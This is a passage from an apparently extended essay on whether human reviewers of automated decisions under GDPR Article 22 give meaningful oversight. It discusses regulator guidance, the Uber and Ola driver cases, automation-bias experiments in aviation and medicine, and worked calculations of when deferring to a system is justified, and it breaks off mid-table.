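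In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later advised the state secretary responsible for taxation that the official handling a case must know how the automated process works and understand how it shapes the final decision. The organisation must also be able to account for this if necessary, so that a person selected for a check can defend themselves in court. The Autoriteit had not investigated what the tax authority's staff did in practice.

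According to the same advice, public bodies may use automated risk selection without a special law if an official carries out a meaningful review before the person selected suffers any consequences. If the computer alone decides whether there are consequences, the body needs a specific legal basis. An official who confirms flags without understanding them therefore removes the justification for operating without that legal basis.

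The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's 2025 draft asks that reviewers have at least a general understanding of how an algorithm reaches its results. This applies both to simple rules, which people can generally follow, and to machine learning, where the computer itself determines the link between input and output and even developers may be unable to fully trace the outputs. Reviewers without this understanding would essentially have to reassess the whole case.

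Two of the authority's examples show how much it helps to give reviewers a specific reason for an alert. An algorithm may treat an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma. It may also misinterpret an address field that is empty because the applicant's address is protected. A reviewer can spot either mistake quickly if they know which entry triggered the alert, but a risk score of 0.5 alone doesn't tell them where to look, or even whether 0.5 is high.

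A reviewer who is allowed to see only the algorithm's inputs can do little about facts that those inputs omit. In another Dutch example, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. The assessor quickly notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day, which is information the algorithm lacks. The authority does not conclude that reviewers should always collect more data, because an extra enquiry can burden the person and data protection law restricts what an organisation may ask for.

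Reviewers also need some basis for disagreeing. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, describes a May 2021 decision by Portugal's data protection authority about a university's plan to monitor exams. Software would analyse students' behaviour through their webcams and calculate how likely they were to be cheating. Professors would then decide whether to investigate. The university argued that the professors had the final say. But the authority found that they had no guidance on interpreting the scores and no criteria for their decisions, and that this could lead them to routinely validate the system's results.

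The Portuguese authority was predicting how professors would use a proposed system, so the case is not evidence of how they behaved. The prediction is plausible, though, because a professor who sees a cheating score of 70% and doesn't know how often honest students get that score can hardly explain to the university why she ignored it. Mike concludes that a reviewer who lacks an interpretive framework or the authority to decide independently is equivalent to no reviewer, and adds that the SCHUFA ruling confirmed this. That overstates the ruling, since the judges never examined what the bank's employee did.

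### Reviewers who lack expertise

Expertise has two parts, knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the system, and one person may not have both. The AEPD gives the example of an automated medical diagnosis, which only a health professional in the relevant specialty can competently dispute. That specialist may know little about how the software reaches its results or when it tends to fail. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that in such cases the people who decide about individuals work in a team with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm.

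Reviewers with the right expertise can also find it hard to defend their judgement against a number. The Dutch authority imagines software that infers leadership qualities from an applicant's writing. An experienced recruiter interviews the applicant and thinks those qualities are missing, but the software has given the cover letter a 9. The recruiter starts to doubt her own view because it is harder to explain than the score. Her expertise will be of little use if her organisation accepts only reasons as precise as the software's. Even without such a rule, people tend to defer to automated advice, for reasons that the next section covers.

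Several conditions are often missing at once. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes research by Ben Wagner on people who review posts that an algorithm has flagged on a large social network. These reviewers typically have a few seconds for each post, and the low pay does not attract people with legal or technological qualifications. Wagner suggested that companies employ them partly to create an impression of human agency when there is very little. A formal power to overrule the algorithm would not help these workers much if they had neither the training nor the time to use it.

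An organisation can't make up for this by citing the experts who built the system. The ICO notes that hiring managers and psychologists often help design recruitment tools, but it does not count their work as involvement in a decision, because that work ends long before any particular candidate applies.

### The Uber and Ola cases

Drivers for Uber and Ola tested these criteria in court. A group of British drivers and one from Portugal brought three cases in Amsterdam to get fuller access to their personal data, as UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reports. They also wanted to know whether the companies had made automated decisions about them. The district court ruled in March 2021.

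One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. Uber denied that software had made the decision. It said its software detected signs of possible fraud, which a specialised risk team then investigated using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The drivers lost, and De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, a law firm's summary, shows that the court relied on Uber's explanation when it found that there had been meaningful human intervention.

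Uber's procedure has specialists, a protocol and a second opinion, which makes it look better than most on paper, but requiring two people to agree adds little if both see the same alert and neither looks further. The drivers could claim an explanation of the system's logic only if they showed that the decision was automated. They therefore had to prove that the review was nominal before they could get information that might have helped them establish whether it was.

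The drivers suing Ola were more successful, as the district court found that Ola had subjected them to an automated decision under Article 22 involving deductions from their earnings. Their lawyer said he knew of no court that had previously made such a finding about workers.

People often confuse these three cases with a fourth. In April 2021, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed by algorithm, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But Uber did not defend the case, so the court issued a default judgment, which reveals little about what counts as a real review.

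The drivers in the three original cases appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour, treating the account closures as solely automated decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the judges rejected Uber's "human in the loop" argument and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act. They also refused to accept trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

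The appeal court departed from the 2021 ruling mostly because it wanted evidence of what Uber's risk team had done, while the district court had accepted a description of how the team was supposed to work. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers. The company gave no examples or figures to show that the risk team spoke to drivers before deciding.

Contact with the driver matters because a legitimate route can look like fraud. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report from August 2026, Sterling mentions unnecessary detours as one of the patterns that Uber's systems treated as possible fraud. A driver may take a detour to inflate the fare or because the road is closed. Two employees looking at the route on a map can agree that it was too long without learning why the driver took it.

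In the Ola appeal, drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated trips, according to WageIndicator. In its 2024 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concludes from the Uber and Ola judgments that the effects were significant partly because decisions followed one another, each affecting a driver's income. So a company may not be able to dismiss a series of work allocations as trivial, even if a single one hardly seems worth reviewing.

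In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling the drivers had won. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU, reports the resulting penalty.

In August 2026, the Dutch authority imposed a far larger fine on Uber, which was €824,990,000 according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that had received the original complaint. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and that it would appeal.

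That fine is a weaker guide to nominal reviewers than the 2023 judgment, because the regulator found no human involvement. A company that had paid two employees to click through its decisions would have had a better argument, which the appeal court has addressed.

Regulators have sometimes accepted a company's human review as genuine, as in two Spanish decisions that Mike describes. In January 2021 the AEPD found that employees of Caixabank, a Spanish bank, exercised independent judgement when they used customer profiles to make credit and pricing decisions. It still fined the bank €6 million for other breaches, including failing to inform customers properly. In 2022 it accepted that employees of the dating app Grindr analysed automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts. Mike doubts that having such a step should be enough on a platform that handles millions of items a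 day. After the Amsterdam appeal, a company in that position should expect to be asked how its moderators handled particular accounts.

### Low-scoring candidates in the UK recruitment review

The ICO found a less obvious kind of nominal review when it looked at hiring. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about their automated recruitment tools and published its findings on 31 March 2026. The ICO also researched public attitudes and held a roundtable with stakeholders.

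The tools typically scored each candidate's suitability from written applications or skills tests. Most employers told the ICO that this was only decision support. They required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to choose by hand who would go to the next stage. They argued that this made a person meaningfully involved, so the rules on automated decisions did not apply.

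In the evidence the ICO saw, employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers focused on the people at the top of the list and rubber-stamped the rest, or in some cases did nothing about them at all.

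A case study in the ICO's report shows how this happens even with a sensible procedure. A tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated decisions.

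This manager has authority, information and presumably expertise, and uses all of them for the green candidates, but does not review the red candidates diligently. Binns and Veale described the same unevenness as selective automation, except that here a person clicks on every rejection, so the records show a human decision in each case. An employer that evaluates its managers by the quality of their shortlists would not notice the problem either, because the managers choose the shortlisted candidates carefully.

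The ICO wants meaningful human involvement in every decision about a candidate. Employers that can't manage this may let the tool decide, but must then provide the legal safeguards for automated decisions. Both options are more honest than the usual rubber-stamp review, though human involvement could be expensive for an employer with thousands of applicants.

Evidence from about 30 employers can show that the practice exists but not how common it is across the country. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published in May, again refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

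### Few changes may mean an accurate system

Reviewers who almost never change a result may be reviewers in name only, or they may have had little to correct. Poland's system for profiling unemployed people is a well-known example of this ambiguity. From 2014, clerks at job centres interviewed jobseekers with a computerised questionnaire, and software sorted each person into one of three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to researchers at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

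This figure is suspicious, especially since Panoptykon's researchers linked it to clerks' lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and belief that the software was objective. But it doesn't prove rubber-stamping, though critics often treat it as proof, because it doesn't show how many wrong profiles the clerks let through. Suppose the software profiles 1,000 people and the clerks change 8 results. If exactly those 8 were wrong, the clerks caught every error. If 100 were wrong, they caught at most 8% of them. The share of errors caught can't exceed the number of changes divided by the number of errors, so the first thing to find out is how often the software was wrong.

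The figure may also understate the clerks' influence. They conducted the interviews, so a clerk who expected an unsuitable profile could in principle have recorded an answer differently before the software calculated the profile, and the case would then appear in the statistics as agreement.

Having reviewers decide some cases before they see the machine's output is a useful check, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends it as a test of whether they have enough room for their own judgement. If Polish clerks working this way had chosen the same profile as the software in 99 cases out of 100, their low override rate would have been unremarkable. If they had chosen a different profile in 15 cases out of 100 but overridden the software in only one after seeing its result, the software's accuracy could not easily explain the difference. They might still have been right to defer to the software,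 since it may have used information they had overlooked. To find out, someone would have to compare the disputed profiles with what later happened to the jobseekers, or ask experienced staff to assess the cases independently.

Useful evidence also includes records of whether reviewers opened the file, asked the person a question or noted why they agreed, and whether they changed more results when the data were incomplete or the system had a known fault. Uber failed to produce this sort of evidence. Organisations can also test directly how many errors their reviewers catch, as a later section explains.

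In 2019, the ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions might count as solely automated. Frequent agreement was a reason to investigate, but the problem was the lack of evidence of assessment. Mike favours a stricter rule that would require a controller to show that a person materially intervened in the individual decision in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, this rule would fail a careful reviewer who examined a correct result and left it unchanged.

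It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the organisation because it holds the files and logs. But in hiring, even the employer may not know how accurate its tool is, because it learns how well the people it hired perform but not how the rejected candidates would have done. A manager who says candidates marked red are nearly always unsuitable may be right, but has no good way of knowing this without reading at least some of their applications.

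A rubber stamp is not a human decision, even when the system is highly accurate. An organisation that trusts its system's accuracy can argue for letting it decide openly, under one of the exceptions in Article 22 and with the safeguards that come with it, instead of appointing a nominal reviewer.

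## Why capable reviewers defer to the machine

A loan officer can have the power to reverse an automated refusal, the applicant's complete file and twenty years of experience, and still confirm a refusal that the file shows to be wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output, or to overlook problems it fails to flag, when other available evidence should lead them to a different decision. An officer who had no way to discover that a score was wrong also made a mistake by accepting it, but automation bias did not cause that mistake.

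### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission occurs when a person follows a wrong output. For example, a benefits official might stop a payment because software flagged undeclared income, even though bank statements in the file show the money was a loan from a relative. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out. An official who relies on software to list a claimant's entitlements may miss a supplement that the software left out, and the claimant won't know to ask for it.

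A wrong decision doesn't prove bias, since the reviewer might have got the case wrong without any help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the problem in pathology, reports that Goddard and colleagues suggested a stricter measure in their 2012 review of the medical research: counting the cases in which someone first reaches the right answer and then gives it up for the system's wrong one. Few offices could count these cases, because their reviewers see the system's output from the start and nobody knows what they would have decided alone.

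### The flight simulator experiments

Much of the early research came from aviation. In a 1999 paper, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid. The trade magazine Aviation Today (2000) said the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the procedure in detail.

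Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press the correct button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events at which it gave no prompt, while students without the aid missed 0.18. At six other events the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none.

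The students using the aid had everything they needed on the screen, so missing information can't explain their errors. General inattention can't explain them either, because the students without the aid rarely missed the same events. But students earning course credit have less reason to concentrate than pilots or caseworkers, so the exact numbers may not apply to professionals.

The same experiment shows why organisations install such aids. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. They did better overall but much worse when the aid failed. An organisation that looked only at total accuracy would consider this a success. But a person with a right to a human decision needs the reviewer to notice if the machine fails in their own case.

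### Saved effort

Checking an output takes much more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so required extra effort. Those with a favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer of them.

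Office software often creates the same imbalance, for instance when one click confirms a refusal but reversing it requires a written justification. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people also defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. Time pressure increases deference in some studies but not in others, so a heavy workload probably aggravates the problem without being its only cause.

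Explanations do not reliably help reviewers, even though the previous section argued that reviewers need to know why a system flagged a case. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept an output whether or not it was correct. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a finding that may reconcile these studies with that argument: explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than solving the task from scratch. For example, a note that an alert came from an empty address field gives the official something to look up, whereas a fluent paragraph about the applicant's overall risk profile may only make the score sound better founded.

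### The authority of the machine

People may also follow a machine because they think it is more reliable than their own judgment. The students' questionnaire answers partly support this. Those who believed the aid improved their accuracy made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it often gave wrong directions made fewer.

Yet the students knew the aid could make mistakes. On average they estimated that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to stop them from deferring to it.

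It is also unclear how much of this deference depends on the advice coming from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. In other research, people punished a machine expert more heavily than a human one for the same error rate.

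Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. If so, a bank would gain little by having one employee turn the score into a written recommendation for another, who could be just as inclined to accept a colleague's recommendation as the score itself.

Language models may make the problem worse, since they can state wrong answers in confident, fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

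### Shared responsibility

A machine's output gives the reviewer someone or something else to blame. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisational responsibility, argues that people who rely on mental shortcuts find it easier to assign responsibility to the system. People who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information.

In the flight experiment, students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors. The link was especially strong for errors of commission, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed that they had relied on the aid and described their behaviour accordingly.

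Skitka reports a further experiment in which adding a second person did not help. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. The students followed 3.25 of six wrong recommendations on average, and the pairs did no better than the people working alone, either on this measure or at noticing unannounced events. One possible reason is that people put in less effort when they share a task. The co-pilots in the pairs also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which left them little time to watch the instruments, but colleagues who give second opinions in an office have other work too.

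Uber required two employees to agree before it closed a driver's account, but that rule offers little protection if each assumes that the other, or the software, has already checked.

Accountability can also push reviewers to defer to the machine, as the Dutch data protection authority's warning about blame suggests. If officials must justify every override but never a confirmation, they are accountable only for mistaken overrides.

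### Loss of vigilance when errors are rare

A reviewer who checks a good system will find nothing wrong most of the time. After several hundred correct outputs, the reviewer naturally looks less closely at the next one. The aid in the flight experiment missed only six events in 100, which was reliable enough that the students watched the gauges less carefully.

Reviewers may also overestimate how good the system is because they seldom learn about the errors they let through. Each missed error looks to them like a correct decision, which makes checking seem less necessary.

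### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* considers a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category, after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the following 40 were wrong.

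| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists with some cases they would otherwise have misread, so the gap in accuracy between cases with correct and incorrect suggestions reflects both that help and the harm from incorrect ones.

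*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that compared decisions made with AI advice to a baseline without it. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, and wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, clinicians in one study accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heart rhythm in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary drug treatment. Other researchers found that when computer-aided detection software failed to mark cancers correctly, people reading the scans missed some that they had found without it.

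*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from the errors of language models. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, by now an old model. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

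The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The averages include three patients for whom both groups had sound advice, so the difference on the other three was probably about twice as large. Participants were free to ignore the recommendations, but about 70% used them, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

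The trial shows that a course in critical evaluation did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. It can't show how much of the gap was due to bias, because no group worked without AI. The physicians given flawed advice also did not get good advice on three patients, which alone would have lowered their scores relative to the other group.

The experiments also contain far more errors than a useful system would make. Half of the flawed group's recommendations were wrong in the Pakistan experiment, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong in the mammography study. Reviewers who see that many errors have a good chance of becoming suspicious. They would have less reason to suspect a system that fails once in a hundred cases, so the laboratory figures may understate how often people miss a rare error.

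### Experts who ignore good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of distrusting or disregarding an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it fail. Roughly 75% of studies on the topic find this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, according to an essay in the medical journal JAMA reported by Medical Economics.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians who had accepted more of its answers would presumably have done better.

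Deference does not always appear outside the laboratory. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in clinics, researchers looked for signs that a chatbot's assessments had influenced the physicians who received them. They could barely distinguish these physicians' notes from those of colleagues who had not used the chatbot, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's output, so we cannot tell from the trial whether the physicians would have caught them.

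*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Participants made an initial identification and then received advice that could contradict it. In both groups, participants switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice in fewer than 10% of the analysed responses. But few reviewers of automated decisions commit to an answer before they see the system's advice, as these participants did.

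*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that the type of task helps explain these conflicting results. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the answer, such as whether a gauge is in its red zone. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales or whether a defendant will appear in court.

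Article 22 covers both decisions that are close to diagnosis, such as checking whether a benefit claimant declared all their income, and forecasts, such as predicting whether OQ would repay a loan. The medical and aviation figures are therefore a better guide to the first kind than to the second.

### Selective adherence

A reviewer can defer to some outputs and resist others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for following advice when it matches a stereotype. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted the other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias.

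In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. When they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, this pattern did not appear. They suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which would be encouraging, but the effect may not last.

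A respectable average can conceal selective adherence. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 50 applicants from the majority and 50 from a minority, and a reviewer corrects 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. The reviewer catches 50% of the errors overall, but 80% in the majority and only 20% in the minority, so the right to a human decision protects minority applicants much less.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined discrimination in a much larger experiment. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended partly on how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. Applicants shown to the hiring professionals had been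 asked to add numbers, and those shown to the bankers had been asked to repay borrowed money.

Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the group using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants often did not follow the model. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. An early account by the EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the study, stated that overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice.

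The grades nevertheless changed the results. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became discrimination against women with the generic model. Participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, despite the warning.

A model can influence a group's decisions even if no individual reviewer seems to defer to it. A slight influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of applications, can determine who is hired. Frequent disagreement with the model would show that an employer's managers were not rubber-stamping, but not that they had prevented discrimination.

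Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants followed the generic model more often when it agreed with their own preferences. Their evidence is mixed, because participants' preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as without one. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the model and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

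### Judges who depart from risk scores

Judges are less likely than most reviewers to feel bound by a score, since they have high status and the final say. Many US courts give them a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence if released before trial. Supporters had expected these scores to reduce detention sharply, but research summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues found either no effect or a much smaller one. Researchers largely attribute this to judges, who varied widely in how far they followed the recommendations.

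These departures did not necessarily correct errors. In one study of bail decisions in Kentucky, the gap in detention between Black and white defendants widened after the scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

In Maryland, the sentencing recommendations that judges received sometimes contained human calculation errors. Judges evidently exercised some judgement, since they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but they were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

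### The call screeners who caught errors

The best evidence that reviewers can resist wrong scores comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced software that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The software marks some high-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a call screener needs a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating.

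The county later discovered that the software had shown screeners scores that were too high or too low because some database queries had wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software's introduction.

Screeners investigated 57% of the reports that had the mandatory label only because of the fault, compared with 66% of all reports with the label. So they set aside wrong labels moderately more often than labels overall, even though this required a supervisor's approval, but most wrong labels still led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a family whose score was miscalculated could still have had problems.

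The screeners did better with scores that were too low. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with an underestimated score but only about 30% of the others. Of the underestimated cases they investigated, more than half led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. If the screeners had relied on the scores alone, they would have missed many of these children, the same error of omission that the flight students made.

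The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they did not clearly treat overestimated cases differently. Their judgement would have helped a family investigated because of an inflated score less than a child whose score was too low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. Screeners heard the call themselves, and they had the access and time to check the original records, which still held the correct data even when the software had read that data as zeros. They had also learned the job before the software existed, so they knew how to assess a case without a score. The researchers were analysing past decisions, so they could not test which of these conditions mattered.

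The last condition may be hard to maintain. New screeners who have always worked with a score may never develop the same skill, and experienced staff can lose it. According to Medical Economics, researchers have documented declining proficiency among endoscopists who became used to AI assistance. An organisation that cites its experts as a safeguard may therefore have a weaker safeguard each year, even if its written procedure stays the same.

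Most scores in the study were nearly right. Faults were often mild, and screeners generally had good reason to give the score some weight. After the software arrived, their decisions followed the scores more closely, and a larger share of investigations led to services. It was sensible for screeners to rely partly on the scores and make exceptions where the records suggested a different decision.

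### When following the machine is justified

A person is justified in relying on a machine when it is more likely to be right than they are, given everything they know about the case. Automation bias is following the machine even when the evidence favours the person's own judgement. A simple calculation shows why this distinction is hard to act on.

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant's income is below a limit, and is right 97% of the time. A reviewer working without it is right 90% of the time. Assume that their errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong in the cases that the system gets wrong. Out of 1,000 cases:

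- both are right in 873
- only the system is right in 97
- only the reviewer is right in 27
- both are wrong in 3.

The reviewer and the machine disagree in 124 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer is right in 27 of these, or about 22%. A reviewer who always insisted on their own answer would correct 27 errors and introduce 97 new ones, reducing accuracy from 97% to 90%. If the reviewer knows only that they disagree with the machine, the sensible choice is to defer.

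But that policy corrects none of the system's 30 errors. To improve on the system, the reviewer has to recognise the disagreements in which the system is probably wrong. Suppose that in 20 of the 124 disagreements the reviewer has found something specific, such as a payslip that belongs to another person, and is right in 18 of them. Overriding the system only in those 20 cases corrects 18 errors and introduces 2, which raises accuracy to 98.6%. This reviewer overrides only 2% of the system's decisions but catches 60% of its errors.

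General overriding becomes less useful as the system improves. The next table keeps the reviewer at 90% and changes only the system's accuracy.

| System's accuracy | System's errors per 1,000 cases | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Disagreements in which the reviewer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 260 | 180 (69%) |
| 90% | 100 | 180 | 90 (50%) |
| 97% | 30 | 124 | 27 (22%) |
| 99% | 10 | 108 | 9 (8%) |

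With the 80% system, a confident reviewer should usually trust their own answer. With the 99% system, the same confidence would be misplaced in 11 out of 12 disagreements. The reviewer is equally competent in both cases, but most disagreements with the 99% system come from the reviewer's mistakes.

The reviewer's opinion is still useful. With the 97% system, the 124 disagreements contain 27 of the 30 errors. A 22% chance that the reviewer is right is too low to justify reversing a refusal immediately, but more than enough to justify phoning the applicant. Where a wrong refusal would do much more harm than a wrong approval, it might even be reasonable to decide in the applicant's favour without certainty.

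The benefit depends on the reviewer forming a view before accepting the system's. A reviewer who starts from the output and finds reasons to agree will rarely disagree, and the 27 errors will look like the hundreds of correct cases around them. Automation bias therefore does harm even when deferring would be right in most disagreements, because reviewers miss the cases that deserve a second look.

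The assumption that errors are independent is also optimistic, because the same incorrect record can mislead both the system and the reviewer. Suppose they are both wrong in 20 cases instead of 3, with their individual accuracy unchanged. They then disagree in 90 cases, and the reviewer is right in only 10 of those. The reviewer now agrees with two-thirds of the system's errors and would need information from outside the file to find them.

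An average can mislead in the other direction too. The 97% system might be right only 60% of the time for claimants with foreign income documents, who were rare in its training data. If the reviewer is still right 90% of the time for this group and the errors are again independent, the reviewer will be right in about 86% of their disagreements. A reviewer who had learned from general experience to trust the system would be wrong to trust it here. Whether reviewers should rely on the system therefore depends on the type of case, and they can't judge that unless someone has measured its accuracy for each type.

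For forecasts, these figures may not exist at all. Sargeant and colleagues point out that when a credit decision is made, there is no correct answer to compare the prediction with, and the reviewer has no better access to the future than the model. But a loan officer can check whether the information behind the prediction is correct and complete. A wrong debt entry is a good reason to depart from a score, and a much stronger one than a feeling that the applicant is reliable.

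Rare errors also take longer to find. If an independent check takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 files takes about 167 hours. Even a perfect reviewer would find an error only about every five and a half hours with the 97% system, and every 17 hours with the 99% system. On all the other files, careful review would lead to the same decisions as rubber-stamping.

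## How case-load pressure shortens review

A reviewer who is able and willing to correct a machine still needs time to read the case. Suppose five reviewers each have 140 working hours a month, or 42,000 minutes between them. If software produces 12,000 decisions a month for them to check, they have 3.5 minutes for each one.

Reading a file properly might take 20 minutes. At that pace, the five reviewers can finish 2,100 of the 12,000 files each month, or 17.5%. They could cover every file by spending 3.5 minutes on each, but then nobody would get a proper review. To review every file properly, the organisation would need 29 reviewers.

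Automation tends to create this shortfall because software can produce more decisions without more staff. The table shows an imaginary office that starts with as many cases as its staff can read.

| Stage | Reviewers | Cases per month | Minutes per case | Share of cases that can get 20 minutes |
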